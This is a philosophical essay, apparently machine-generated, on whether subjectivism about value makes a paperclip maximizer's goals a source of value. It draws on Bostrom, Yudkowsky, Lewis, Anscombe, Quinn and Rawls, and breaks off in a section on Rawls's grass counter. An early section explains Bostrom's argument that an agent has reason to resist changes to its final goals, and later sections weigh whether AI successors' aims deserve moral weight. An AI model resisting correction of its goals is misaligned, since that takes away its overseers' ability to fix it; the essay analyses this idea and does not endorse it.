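# Does subjectivism make a paperclip maximizer's goals a source of value?

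## Paperclip maximizers and subjectivism about value

Subjectivism is the view that what is valuable, or what an agent has reason to do, depends on agents' attitudes, such as their desires or cares. For a subjectivist, a garden or a friendship matters because someone wants it or cares about it, and nothing would matter if nobody ever cared about anything. The view has many defenders when applied to humans, but it is harder to accept for a paperclip maximizer, an imagined, highly capable AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Critics ask why paperclips don't become valuable once such a machine wants them, if wanting something is enough to make it valuable.

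The machine comes from writing on the risks of advanced AI, and subjectivism from moral philosophy.

### The machine and its goal

The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to alter it. He imagined well-meaning programmers making a mistake in designing the machine's goals, after which the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

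The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the machine more exactly in *Paperclip maximizer*. Between any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. In the fuller version, its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, and nothing else counts. A thousand paperclips that last two years score the same as two thousand that last one year.

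A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else. An office manager who orders paperclips has an instrumental goal, because she wants to keep papers together and would switch to staples if they worked as well. Paperclips are the maximizer's final goal, so for it a paperclip drifting through empty space is as good as any other. The maximizer would also have many instrumental goals. Yudkowsky mentions matter, energy, scientific knowledge and the technology to colonize galaxies, all of which are useful for making paperclips.

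Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He allows exceptions, in which an agent might adopt a new final goal so that trading partners can trust it, or drop part of a goal that takes too much storage. But an agent that cares only about paperclips has no reason to give up that goal merely because humans find it pointless.

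According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature first appeared, paperclips were chosen because they have little apparent danger or emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky chose them deliberately to break his audience's temptation to sympathize with the machine's preferences.

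Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) describes a game between humanity and a paperclip maximizer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In Yudkowsky's version, four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only substance that cures it can also make paperclips. If both players cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gains two paperclips. If only humanity betrays, three billion people live and the machine gains nothing. If only the machine betrays, nobody lives and it gains three paperclips. If both betray, one billion people live and the machine gains one paperclip. Yudkowsky says he picked the numbers to make readers indignant at trading human lives for a couple of paperclips. He adds that the machine feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips,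 no hurt at losing them and no sense of betrayal.

Yudkowsky stipulates a goal that looks worthless and an agent that feels nothing, but either feature can occur without the other. One can imagine a machine that adores paperclips, or one that works to cure cancer and feels nothing about it. Someone who resists the idea that the maximizer's success is worth anything may be reacting to either feature, and we can't tell which from the example alone.

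LessWrong's newer name for the paperclip maximizer, "squiggle maximizer", reflects a dispute about how the machine gets its goal. Many readers assumed that somebody had told it to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes produced an arbitrary one instead. The difference matters a good deal to engineers, but less to a theory on which attitudes create value, since human desires also have causes that nobody chose.

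### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles on a graph whose points stand for possible agents. The thesis is his answer to the common first reaction that nothing so clever as a paperclip maximizer could go on wanting something so stupid.

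Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man therefore prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, because the man could still be highly intelligent by this definition. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts that nobody could fully grasp without wanting to act on them, a machine might still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them fully.

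Bostrom also sees support for the thesis in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, the maximizer could learn everything, including everything about human ethics, without acquiring a new final goal from it. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for instance if a sufficiently strong standing desire could override any motivation that beliefs supply.

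Some combinations of intelligence and goals do fail, though not for reasons that apply to maximizing paperclips. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A goal may also have to connect with an agent's decision-making to count as its own. And a highly intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis that excludes goals too unwieldy for any working mind, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

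Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of how it works. The article argues for the strong form by analogy with humans. If aliens offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wants paperclips without being paid for them faces the same practical problem, so it should be able to solve it at least as well.

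The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. Nor does it imply that all goals are equally likely, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes wording that encourages readers to infer likelihood from possibility. That inference is a concern for AI forecasters, but a philosopher testing a theory of value needs only the possibility of a paperclip maximizer.

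The orthogonality thesis also doesn't settle what is good. Arbital describes it as a claim about which minds can exist, and denies that it implies moral relativism, the doctrine that all moralities are equally valid. According to the article, a maximizer that takes a person apart for the atoms is computing which action leads to more paperclips, not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life. So one can accept the thesis and still hold that paperclips are worthless.

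If a paperclip maximizer only computes how many paperclips will follow from each action, it may have no opinion that paperclips, or anything else, are good. It has a goal in the sense that it chooses actions according to how many paperclips they will produce. Whether having a goal in this sense is the kind of attitude that could make something valuable depends on the version of subjectivism.

### What subjectivists believe

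The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) opens with Max and Caroline deciding whether to have dinner at a restaurant called the Alcove. Caroline mentions that it serves onion rings the size of doughnuts, and Max mentions how hard it is to park there. Both feel some tug from each consideration, which is a sign, though perhaps not a perfect one, that these really are reasons.

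Now suppose instead that fried food turns Max's stomach. The onion rings are as large as before and still give Caroline a reason to go, but they give Max none. The natural explanation is that she likes onion rings and he does not. Subjectivists explain all reasons this way, including those concerning careers, children and justice. Wiland (2015) writes in *Reasons for action* that they think you have reason to do only what you want. Objectivists reply that reasons usually explain desires, rather than the reverse. On their account, Caroline's reason is that she would enjoy the meal, and enjoyment is worth having whether or not she wants it at the moment.

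Subjectivists differ over whether their theory is about reasons for action, welfare, or value in general. Suppose Caroline skips dinner and spends a wet evening collecting money for flood victims she will never meet. A subjectivist about reasons for action says that she had reason to do it because she cares about those people. Although she did what she wanted, the evening may have been bad for her welfare, meaning how well things go for her, because she came home cold and hungry. Some subjectivists about welfare therefore count only her desires about her own life. A subjectivist about value in general makes the larger claim that flood relief is good only because somebody cares about it. Wiland likewise warns that wellbeing, desires and motives differ in important ways, even if the theories built on them look similar.

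The differences between these forms of subjectivism are larger when the agent is a paperclip maximizer. Subjectivism about reasons implies that the machine has reason to make paperclips, which is fairly easy to accept because it commits nobody else to anything. Subjectivism about welfare may imply that the machine is better off with each new paperclip, which is odder because its goal concerns paperclips and not itself. Subjectivism about value in general seems to imply that the paperclips are good. This could mean that they are good only relative to the machine, because its own attitudes support them, or that they are impartially good, so that everyone has some reason to want more of them. The full objection depends on inferring the second claim from the first.

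Subjectivists also disagree about which attitudes count. Suppose Caroline wants the onion rings but does not know that the kitchen fries them in peanut oil, which she is allergic to. If her actual desires count, she has a reason to order them. Many subjectivists instead count idealized desires, the ones she would have if she were informed, coherent and clear-thinking, and on that view she has no reason to order them. This choice is independent of the choice of subject matter, so a subjectivist can count actual desires in a theory of reasons and idealized desires in a theory of welfare.

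One attraction of subjectivism is that it does not require value that exists independently of minds, so subjectivists do not have to explain what such value would consist of or how anyone could find out about it. They appeal instead to desires and cares, which everyone already believes in for other reasons.

The second attraction of subjectivism concerns a person's own good. Suppose opera bores Max, would still bore him however much he learned about it, and has no connection to anything he cares about or ever would care about. Opera then hardly seems good for *him*. Subjectivists can explain why, since they hold that what is good for a person must connect with that person's own attitudes. Objectivists can reply that much of what they count as good, such as friendship and enjoyment, already involves liking something, so people whose lives are good by objectivist standards will seldom be indifferent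 to them. This answer is only partial, because it makes the connection likely without guaranteeing it, as subjectivism does.

Neither attraction depends on the agent being human. If a theory can explain value for people without mind-independent value, it can do the same for machines. Paperclips are also what the maximizer cares about most, so their value would not be alien to it. Subjectivists who want to deny that the machine's goals are a source of value will have to say what it lacks that people have.

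### Consciousness and the uninhabited society

A paperclip maximizer may lack phenomenal consciousness. An agent is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that agent. There is something it is like to stub a toe, but there is presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat, even though a thermostat registers the temperature and acts to change it. A paperclip maximizer is defined only by how it chooses its actions, so it could be conscious or have no more inner life than a thermostat. Yudkowsky stipulates that his machine feels no pleasure or pain, but this does not quite settle whether it is conscious, because a mind might experience colors or sounds and be indifferent to all of them.

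Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, illustrates how important this can seem. He imagines a future in which people can upload their minds to computers and copy them. Uploads that compete for work begin to buy mental functions from specialists, such as modules for arithmetic and language, and eventually an executive module to run their lives. Those that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a technologically advanced society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, none of them conscious. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society", with great wealth but nobody to benefit from it.

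Whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems to him to make no fundamental moral difference. He is explicit that the catastrophe is the machines' lack of consciousness and of a welfare that matters, not their having replaced biological humans. He supports this mostly by appealing to how people already judge such things. He observes that we value corporations and states only as far as they serve conscious beings, and that we do not think it wrong to erase a piece of computer code. He also does not think consciousness is enough. In a companion scenario, the workers of the future are conscious but do nothing except repetitive drudgery, and he considers that world radically impoverished too.

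Many people share Bostrom's judgment about the uninhabited society, but a subjectivist cannot accept it without further argument. The society might achieve many goals on an enormous scale. If having a goal is enough to make its object valuable, then the society contains a great deal of value, whether or not anyone feels anything. If it is not enough, the subjectivist must explain what else an attitude needs to make its object valuable, without appealing to the mind-independent value that subjectivism rejects. The paperclip maximizer raises the same problem with a single agent and a single goal. If things are valuable because agents want or care about them, does a paperclip maximizer's goal make paperclips valuable, and does it give anyone else a reason to want more of them?

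## The objection, premise by premise

Critics of subjectivism use the paperclip maximizer in a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a view by deriving something absurd from it. In this argument, a valuer is an agent whose attitudes can make something valuable if subjectivism is true. A successor is an agent or civilization that takes over from humanity in directing the future.

1. Whatever a valuer has as a final goal is thereby valuable.
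2. Having goals that guide its behavior is enough to make an agent a valuer.
3. A paperclip maximizer has goals that guide its behavior, and its only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible.
4. So paperclips are valuable, and a civilization that fills space with them is a valuable successor to ours.
5. That is absurd, so premise 1 or premise 2 is false.

Premise 1 is the simplest form of subjectivism about value in general. The word "thereby" matters because everyone agrees paperclips are useful for holding papers together. According to premise 1, the maximizer's goal would make them valuable even in a universe without paper.

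Which systems count as valuers under premise 2 depends on what it takes to have a goal. If a system has a goal whenever we can usefully predict its behavior by supposing that it has one, then a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees and is a valuer under premise 2. If having a goal also requires a model of the world and some ability to plan, the thermostat has no goal, but the maximizer still does. Premise 3 is therefore hard to deny on any reasonable account of goals.

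The first half of the conclusion, that paperclips are valuable, follows from the premises as long as "valuable" keeps the same meaning throughout. The second half needs further support, because a change can produce something valuable and still make things worse overall. A town that loses its hospital and gains a good bakery has gained something valuable, but few people would call the exchange an improvement. Similarly, a universe of paperclips could contain some value and still be a terrible replacement for human civilization. Premise 1 supports this, because humans have final goals too and the maximizer would destroy most of what they value. Critics can answer that paperclips drifting through dead space are worth nothing at all, so it is a mistake to credit them with even a little value. The conclusion to test is therefore the weaker one, that the paperclips have some value.

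### Three meanings of "valuable"

If "valuable" means good relative to a valuer, premise 1 is roughly what subjectivists about reasons believe, and the conclusion is only that the maximizer has reason to make paperclips, which isn't absurd. Two collectors at an auction may each have reason to win the same vase, and neither has reason to stop bidding merely because the other wants it. Likewise, the maximizer's reason to make paperclips doesn't by itself give anyone else a reason to help. Objectivists may deny that the maximizer has even this reason, since they think a worthless goal gives nobody a reason. But they would say the same of a human with a worthless goal, so the maximizer gives them no new argument.

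"Valuable" could instead refer to welfare. Premise 1 then implies that a paperclip in another galaxy makes the maximizer better off even if it never hears about it. This is strange, but the premise has strange implications for humans too. If the money Caroline collected rescues a family and she never learns of it, the rescue still makes her own life go better. Subjectivists who count only desires about one's own life avoid this result, but the maximizer has no such desires except as means to paperclips. By their standard, paperclips don't make it better off, and it may have no welfare.

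Even if each paperclip makes the maximizer better off, the critic still has to assume that any individual's welfare gives everyone some reason to want it. Many people accept this for humans and animals but would hesitate to accept it for a machine that feels nothing. They may hesitate only because they doubt the machine has any welfare.

The remaining meaning is impartial good. If paperclips are impartially good, a nurse in Lisbon has some reason to want more of them in a distant galaxy because a machine there has them as its goal. This is the conclusion critics find absurd. But this reading also makes premise 1 much stronger, since it now implies that any valuer's final goal gives everyone a reason, whereas subjectivists about reasons hold only that it gives the valuer one.

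The argument is persuasive partly because a reader can accept premise 1 as a claim about what is good relative to a valuer, then read the conclusion as a claim about impartial good. The conclusion is harmless if "valuable" means good relative to a valuer throughout, but if it means impartially good throughout, many subjectivists don't accept premise 1.

### The bridge premise

The critic can repair the argument by adding the bridge premise that whatever is good relative to any valuer is thereby impartially good to some degree. Then, if paperclips are good relative to the maximizer, the absurd conclusion follows.

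Subjectivism about reasons does not contain the bridge premise and is difficult to combine with it. Human happiness is good relative to humans, so according to the bridge premise it is impartially good, and everyone, including the maximizer, has some reason to want it for its own sake. But according to subjectivism about reasons, the maximizer has no such reason, because its attitudes support nothing except paperclips. To avoid this contradiction, a subjectivist about reasons would have to show that every possible valuer cares about the goals of all the others, or would care after enough reflection, which is unlikely if the orthogonality thesis is true.

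One argument for the bridge premise is that someone who demands that others take her goals seriously, merely because she has them, cannot consistently ignore theirs. This is right, but she need not make the demand. She can hold that each agent's goals give reasons only to that agent, which treats everyone alike without implying that there is any impartial good.

Another argument comes from ordinary life. When a man is struggling to lift a stroller onto a train, his goal seems to give the people on the platform some reason to help. A subjectivist can explain this by pointing out that most of them care about strangers, or about living among people who help one another. But many people think that even a bystander who cares about neither has a reason to help. If they are right, subjectivism about reasons is false on grounds unrelated to paperclips.

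Subjectivists about value in general are more vulnerable to this objection. They want to say that flood relief is good, and usually mean more than that it is good relative to Caroline. If they say it is impartially good because she cares about the victims, they have accepted the bridge premise in her case and must either accept it for the maximizer or explain the difference. They could instead deny that a thing's value depends on the attitudes of whoever has it as a goal.

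### Whose attitudes count?

When a human calls a maximizer's paperclips worthless, a subjectivist has to decide whether the human's attitudes or the maximizer's settle the matter. In valuer-tied subjectivism, a thing's value depends on the attitudes of the agent that wants it, so paperclips have value of some sort once a maximizer wants them. In judge-tied subjectivism, value depends on the attitudes of whoever is making the judgment, so someone who doesn't care about paperclips can truly say that they are worthless.

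David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989) gives the best-known theory that can be read as judge-tied. Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He must then explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, uses his own smoking to show how valuing differs from plain desire. He often wanted a cigarette but also wanted to be rid of that desire, so he desired to smoke without valuing it. The ideal conditions for valuing something are those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines it as completely as she can.

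López de Sa takes "we" to cover everyone who is disposed to value the matter at hand as the speaker does. Nolan notes that this group could shrink to the speaker alone. So when a human says that paperclips are worthless, she means roughly that she and people like her, after imagining a universe full of paperclips as completely as they could, would not desire to desire it. This is presumably true of nearly everyone. The maximizer isn't one of "us" on this question, so its attitudes don't affect the answer. The judge-tied subjectivist can therefore reject premise 1, because a thing does not become valuable just by being some valuer's final goal.

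She could still be wrong. Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyzes value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that this makes our beliefs about value automatically true. A person who has never properly imagined something may misjudge how she would respond to it. Perhaps some humans who vividly imagined a machine's delight in its paperclips would find something to value in its universe, though I suspect most would value the delight and not the paperclips.

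Lewis's account of valuing also raises a problem for premise 2. If valuing requires a desire about one's own desires, then a machine that pursues paperclips and never considers its own goals doesn't value anything. A machine that did consider them would want to keep wanting paperclips because, as Bostrom argues, it will make more paperclips if it keeps its goal. But it would want to keep that desire only as a means to making paperclips. An employee who wishes she loved her job only because she would then get promoted faster does not obviously value the job. López de Sa also considers a weaker account, in which valuing a thing is just desiring it without desiring not to desire it. On that account, the unreflective machine would value paperclips, since it has no desires about its own desires.

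The theory also explains why the maximizer could know what humans value and remain unmoved. Lewis connects value with motivation only through a long series of conditions, which López de Sa quotes. If something is a value, and someone is one of "us" and in ideal conditions, then he will value it. If he also desires as he desires to desire, he will desire it, and further conditions have to hold before he acts. The maximizer isn't one of "us", so even the first step doesn't apply to it.

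Lewis had little sympathy for anything like the bridge premise. Nolan quotes his complaint that a fully universal ethics is "a betrayal of our particular affections" and tentatively concludes from two letters of 1991 that Lewis thought different agents have different moral goods to pursue. In the letters, Lewis distinguishes trying to have a property oneself from trying to make the world a certain way. Two people who each want to be courageous have different aims, while two who each want the world to contain the greatest balance of pleasure over pain have the same aim. The maximizer's goal can be shared in this way, since it is met no matter who makes the paperclips. Only agents who already have the goal share it, although its being shareable can make it seem as if it should concern everybody.

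### The costs of a judge-tied answer

If humans can be right that paperclips are worthless, a maximizer that makes value judgments can be right that human joys are worthless, because its attitudes support friendship and music no more than ours support paperclips. A judge-tied subjectivist can still value music and fight to protect it, but cannot say that the maximizer is wrong to call it worthless.

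The two of them don't even seem to contradict each other. Philosophers call this difficulty lost disagreement, and *Disagreeing in context* (Marques 2015) illustrates it with two excellent cooks. Clarissa says that cow's tongue is disgusting, and Jennifer says that it is delicious. If each is speaking only of her own standards, each can accept what the other has said, yet most people feel that the two disagree. When two New Yorkers argue over whether a woman who has won a million dollars is rich, nothing seems left to argue about once each explains what she counts as rich, but Clarissa and Jennifer still appear to disagree after they have explained themselves.

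According to Marques, López de Sa explains the impression of disagreement by saying that people who talk this way presuppose a shared standard. If Clarissa and Jennifer did share a standard, one of them would be wrong. Marques replies that the impression survives even when everyone knows that the standards differ. The explanation helps even less with the maximizer, because nobody who understood the machine would presuppose a shared standard.

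Marques thinks that such disagreements consist in conflicting attitudes, which make it harder for people to coordinate. She has to explain how tastes can conflict in this sense even when everyone can have what they want, as when Jennifer eats the tongue and Clarissa orders something else. She answers that humans evolved emotional responses that help them coordinate, and so hear conflict in differences of taste. The maximizer's case is less puzzling because, in Yudkowsky's dilemma, the same substance can save human lives or become paperclips, and the players want different things done with it. Their conflict is real even if each speaks truly about what is valuable.

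*Evaluative Disagreements* (Díaz Legaspe 2016) describes what people in such a conflict might be doing when they contradict each other. A child says that beets are disgusting, and his mother answers, "No, they are not. Eat them." She may know that he finds them disgusting, but on this account she is refusing to accept his taste as the standard for the conversation. A human who tells a maximizer that paperclips are worthless could likewise be refusing to accept the number of paperclips as the standard for how the world's iron is used. I think this preserves the sense that something is in dispute. But it gives the human no ground for thinking that the machine has overlooked a fact, and the machine is unlikely to adopt her standard because she insists on it.

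An objectivist can say that the maximizer is wrong about music, which is more satisfying, but saying so wouldn't protect us, because a machine that is wrong about music could make paperclips just as efficiently. Being unable to say who is wrong matters more when humans disagree with one another. Suppose one person would welcome a civilization of machines as humanity's successor, another is appalled by the idea, and full imaginative acquaintance would change neither of their minds. If "we" refers only to each speaker and those like her, what each says is true. The judge-tied theory then can't tell them which one is right, although that is probably what they wanted to know.

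Subjectivism faces a further problem if value changes along with our dispositions. López de Sa thinks it does, and compares goodness to being funny. In his view, if everyone's sense of humor had been so different that *The Simpsons* amused nobody, it would not have been funny. By the same reasoning, if a maximizer had rewired human brains long ago so that everybody valued paperclips, paperclips would have been valuable. A subjectivist can avoid this by defining value by the dispositions we actually have, which makes the paperclips in that imagined world worthless. But the people in that world could define value by the dispositions *they* actually have, and could truly say that their paperclips are valuable. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things values, but he admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

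Finally, the theory leaves little room for doubting our own values. Lewis holds that values cannot differ from what we are disposed to value, and he challenges critics to describe in detail a case in which they do. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) thinks that people do entertain this possibility. Someone may care about keeping her surroundings spotless and still doubt that spotlessness has much value. Svavarsdóttir also offers a theological story to supply the detail Lewis asked for. She concludes that his theory fails as an analysis of the ordinary concept of value, though one might defend it as a proposal to reform that concept. Someone might also wonder whether humans are as narrow-minded about joy as the maximizer is about paperclips. Because Lewis's theory ties value to what we are disposed to value, all she can check is whether her imagination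 has failed her.

### Four paperclip maximizers

A judge-tied subjectivist can dismiss paperclips without asking what the machine is like, but for a valuer-tied subjectivist it matters a lot whether the machine is conscious, what it thinks of its goal and whether it feels anything about paperclips. The usual example leaves some of this open, so it helps to separate four versions of the machine that would all make the same number of paperclips.

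| Version | Is it conscious? | Does it examine and endorse its goal? | Does it feel anything about paperclips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare maximizer | No | No | No |
| Reflective maximizer | No | Yes | No |
| Unfeeling maximizer | Yes | Left open | No |
| Devoted maximizer | Yes | Left open | Yes, it loves them |

The bare maximizer tests premise 2 most directly because it has a goal that guides its behavior and little else that anyone would associate with valuing. If its goal makes paperclips valuable, then an agent needs neither consciousness nor reflection to make something valuable.

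Unlike the bare maximizer, the reflective maximizer endorses its goal, meaning that it approves of the goal on reflection. It asks itself whether paperclips are worth pursuing, finds nothing in its other attitudes that counts against them, and keeps pursuing them. Anyone who sees no more value in its paperclips than in the bare maximizer's probably doesn't think that a lack of endorsement was the problem with the bare maximizer.

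The unfeeling maximizer pursues paperclips relentlessly but feels nothing when it sees one. It lacks felt caring, an attitude that includes conscious feeling, such as attraction, joy or distress at how its object fares. This version is useful because people often say consciousness is what matters when they may be thinking of feeling.

The devoted maximizer has plenty of felt caring. It is overjoyed by a new paperclip and grieves over a rusty one. Many people will feel some sympathy for it, which they may not feel for the others. It is also the hardest case for subjectivists who hope to answer the objection by setting stricter conditions on the machine's attitudes, because we can add information and endorsement to its love of paperclips until its attitudes meet every condition that human attitudes meet. If its paperclips still seem worthless, premise 2 is not the problem. However, its joy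 could be valuable even if the paperclips aren't, just as a child's delight in a pebble can be worth having even if the pebble is worthless.

### The available replies

The most direct reply is to deny premise 1. Objectivists say that pursuing a goal has value only if the goal is worth pursuing. Judge-tied subjectivists say that it has value only if the judge's attitudes support the goal, so they must accept that the maximizer is equally entitled to dismiss human joys.

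Denying premise 3 is less promising. One could insist that a machine only behaves as if it had goals, but the critic can then stipulate a machine that has whatever was missing, short of being human, and raise the same objection.

Restrictive replies keep subjectivism but add a condition that goals must meet to confer value. They usually target premise 2 by requiring that an agent's goals be informed, reflectively endorsed or felt. Such a condition needs a justification that doesn't rest on paperclips being worthless. But a maximizer's goals may meet a condition that has a good independent justification, even though the condition's defenders wanted to exclude them.

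A subjectivist can also reject the bridge premise, granting that the maximizer has reason to make paperclips but denying that this gives anyone else a reason. Subjectivists about reasons give up almost nothing by doing this, since their view doesn't depend on the premise. But then human goals don't create impartial good just by being someone's goals either. A subjectivist who wants to say that ending a famine is good for more than the people who care about it will need another basis for that claim.

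Others accept some or all of the conclusion. The philosopher Sharon Street accepts similarly odd conclusions about imagined people with strange aims, though her claims are about what those people have reason to do. Preference utilitarians, who judge actions by how far they satisfy everyone's preferences, may have to count the maximizer's preferences too. Cosmopolitans give weight to the aims of minds very different from ours, including AI successors, and can say that paperclips seem absurd to us mainly because we don't want any. They still have to say how much weight a maximizer's aims should get, especially if maximizers can copy themselves until they outnumber everyone else.

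## Earlier thought experiments about pointless aims

From the 1950s to the 1990s, philosophers imagined people who want mud, count blades of grass, turn on radios, ignore pain on future Tuesdays or live to hurt others, and asked what such people have reason to do. Because these cases are about people, nobody can dismiss them by doubting that a machine could have a mind. The mud and radio cases test premise 2, that having goals is enough to make an agent a valuer. The other three test premise 1, that a valuer's final goals are thereby valuable, since the people in them plainly care about something.

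### Pursuing something without seeing any good in it

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, suggests telling someone that you want a saucer of mud. He will probably ask what for, and you answer that you don't want it for anything, you just want it. If he doesn't dismiss you as mad or assume you are making a philosophical point, he will try to find out what you see in the mud, such as whether it is a symbol of something, is delightful in some way, or gives you something to call your own. If you reply that it is none of these, and that anything at all can be an object of desire, Anscombe thinks you are talking nonsense.

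Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes Anscombe's requirement that to want something, a man must see it "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong about whether the thing has that good, but the good must be a real one. Someone who wants a saucer of mud because he thinks mud cures arthritis meets the requirement even if it cures nothing, because relief from pain is good. Someone who wants the mud because it is in a saucer does not, because being in a saucer is not a form of good.

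A bare maximizer doesn't see paperclips as desirable in any respect, so by Anscombe's standard it doesn't want them, however hard it works to make them. The critic of subjectivism can answer that they claim only that the machine has a goal that guides its behavior. But it is less obvious that a goal could make something valuable if the machine that has it doesn't want anything. Subjectivists can't simply adopt Anscombe's account, though, because it explains wanting in terms of forms of good that don't seem to depend on anyone's wanting them.

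The mud case is also open to doubt, because anyone who asks for mud presumably has some motive. Warren Quinn removed that possibility in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), where he attacks the theory that moral thought rests on attitudes, such as desires and preferences, that cannot be true or false. He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off. The state consists only of this disposition, and he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn cannot see how it gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio, including when doing so has no downside. The state might explain why he does it, but would not make it sensible.

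Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add details to the case. The man's behavior depends on what he believes and what else he wants, so it is not a reflex. He goes into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but stays out if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives. The question is whether he has any reason to turn the radios on, even one that almost anything could outweigh, not whether he has enough reason all things considered.

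Quinn gives no argument for his verdict, so Smithies and Weiss supply one. Suppose the man asks himself why he is turning on radios. He doesn't feel like listening to the radio, he doesn't enjoy turning radios on, and doing so benefits no one. The fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in favor of doing it. He can reasonably conclude only that he has no reason to do it.

He could still be wrong about that, so they add the reflective access constraint, which holds that someone has a reason to do something only if it is rational for him to believe, on reflection alone, that he has one. The radio man's disposition fails this test in two ways. He can discover it only by watching what he does, much as people discover that they hum. And discovering it wouldn't make it rational for him to believe he has a reason, because the mere fact that someone is disposed to act in a certain way doesn't count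 in favor of acting that way.

The principle has some support apart from the radio example. Smithies and Weiss borrow a case from the philosopher Ned Block about a man who forms reliable beliefs about objects in a blind part of his visual field, without consciously seeing them. If he finds himself believing that there is an X there, he seems to have no reason for the belief until he has evidence that such beliefs are usually right. One objection is that people often have reasons they cannot put into words. Smithies and Weiss answer that the belief only has to be rational, and the person need not be able to reach it. Watson has the same evidence as Sherlock Holmes that Moriarty committed the murder, so it is rational for Watson to believe that Moriarty did it, even if he can't work it out.

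The bare maximizer resembles the radio man, except that a single disposition is its only motivation. It might do better on the first part of the test, because a machine that can read its own code doesn't have to infer its goal from its behavior. The second part is harder for it. Code that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips no more counts in favor of paperclips than the man's disposition counts in favor of radios. However, the man thinks he is wasting his time partly because he would like to do other things with it. The machine has no other final goal, so nothing could make paperclips look like a waste to it.

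Even if the argument works, it concerns what it is rational for the man to do given what he knows, not what is valuable. An objectivist could accept it and still say that a thing may be valuable when nobody can see why. This is harder for a subjectivist to say, because on her view the value of a playing radio would have to come from the man's own state. It would be odd if that state made a playing radio valuable without giving him any reason to turn it on.

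She can avoid the problem by denying that the man desires to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss deny it too, and so reject theories on which a desire is just whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. The bare maximizer then has no desires either, and having a goal is not enough to make an agent a valuer. But she must then say what else a desire requires, and people who agree with Quinn's verdict disagree about what the radio man lacks. Quinn thinks he lacks the thought that turning on radios leads to something good or away from something bad. Objectivists can point instead to the lack of any actual value in a radio's being on. According to Smithies and Weiss, he lacks a feeling, or a disposition to feel. Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) similarly distinguishes wanting in a merely behavioral sense from genuine attraction.

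Quinn's answer threatens to be circular for a subjectivist. If the man must first think that it is good for radios to be on, and its being good consists in his having the right attitude toward it, then he is using that attitude to support itself. He could appeal to his other attitudes instead, as people do when they decide that a habit fits the rest of their lives. The maximizer cannot do this, because its only other attitudes serve its goal.

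### Strange aims in people who do care

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) describes an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls would be surprised to meet him and would first look for another explanation, such as an aversion to human company that he developed early in life and that leads him to count grass to avoid people. But if he naturally enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

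Philosophers now often use the grass counter as an objection to theories that base welfare on desire, but Rawls introduced him for a different purpose. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that would be rational for them to follow. He also thinks people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex, so someone who can play both chess and checkers usually prefers chess. The grass counter is an exception, and Rawls wants to show that his definition doesn't depend on this generalization.

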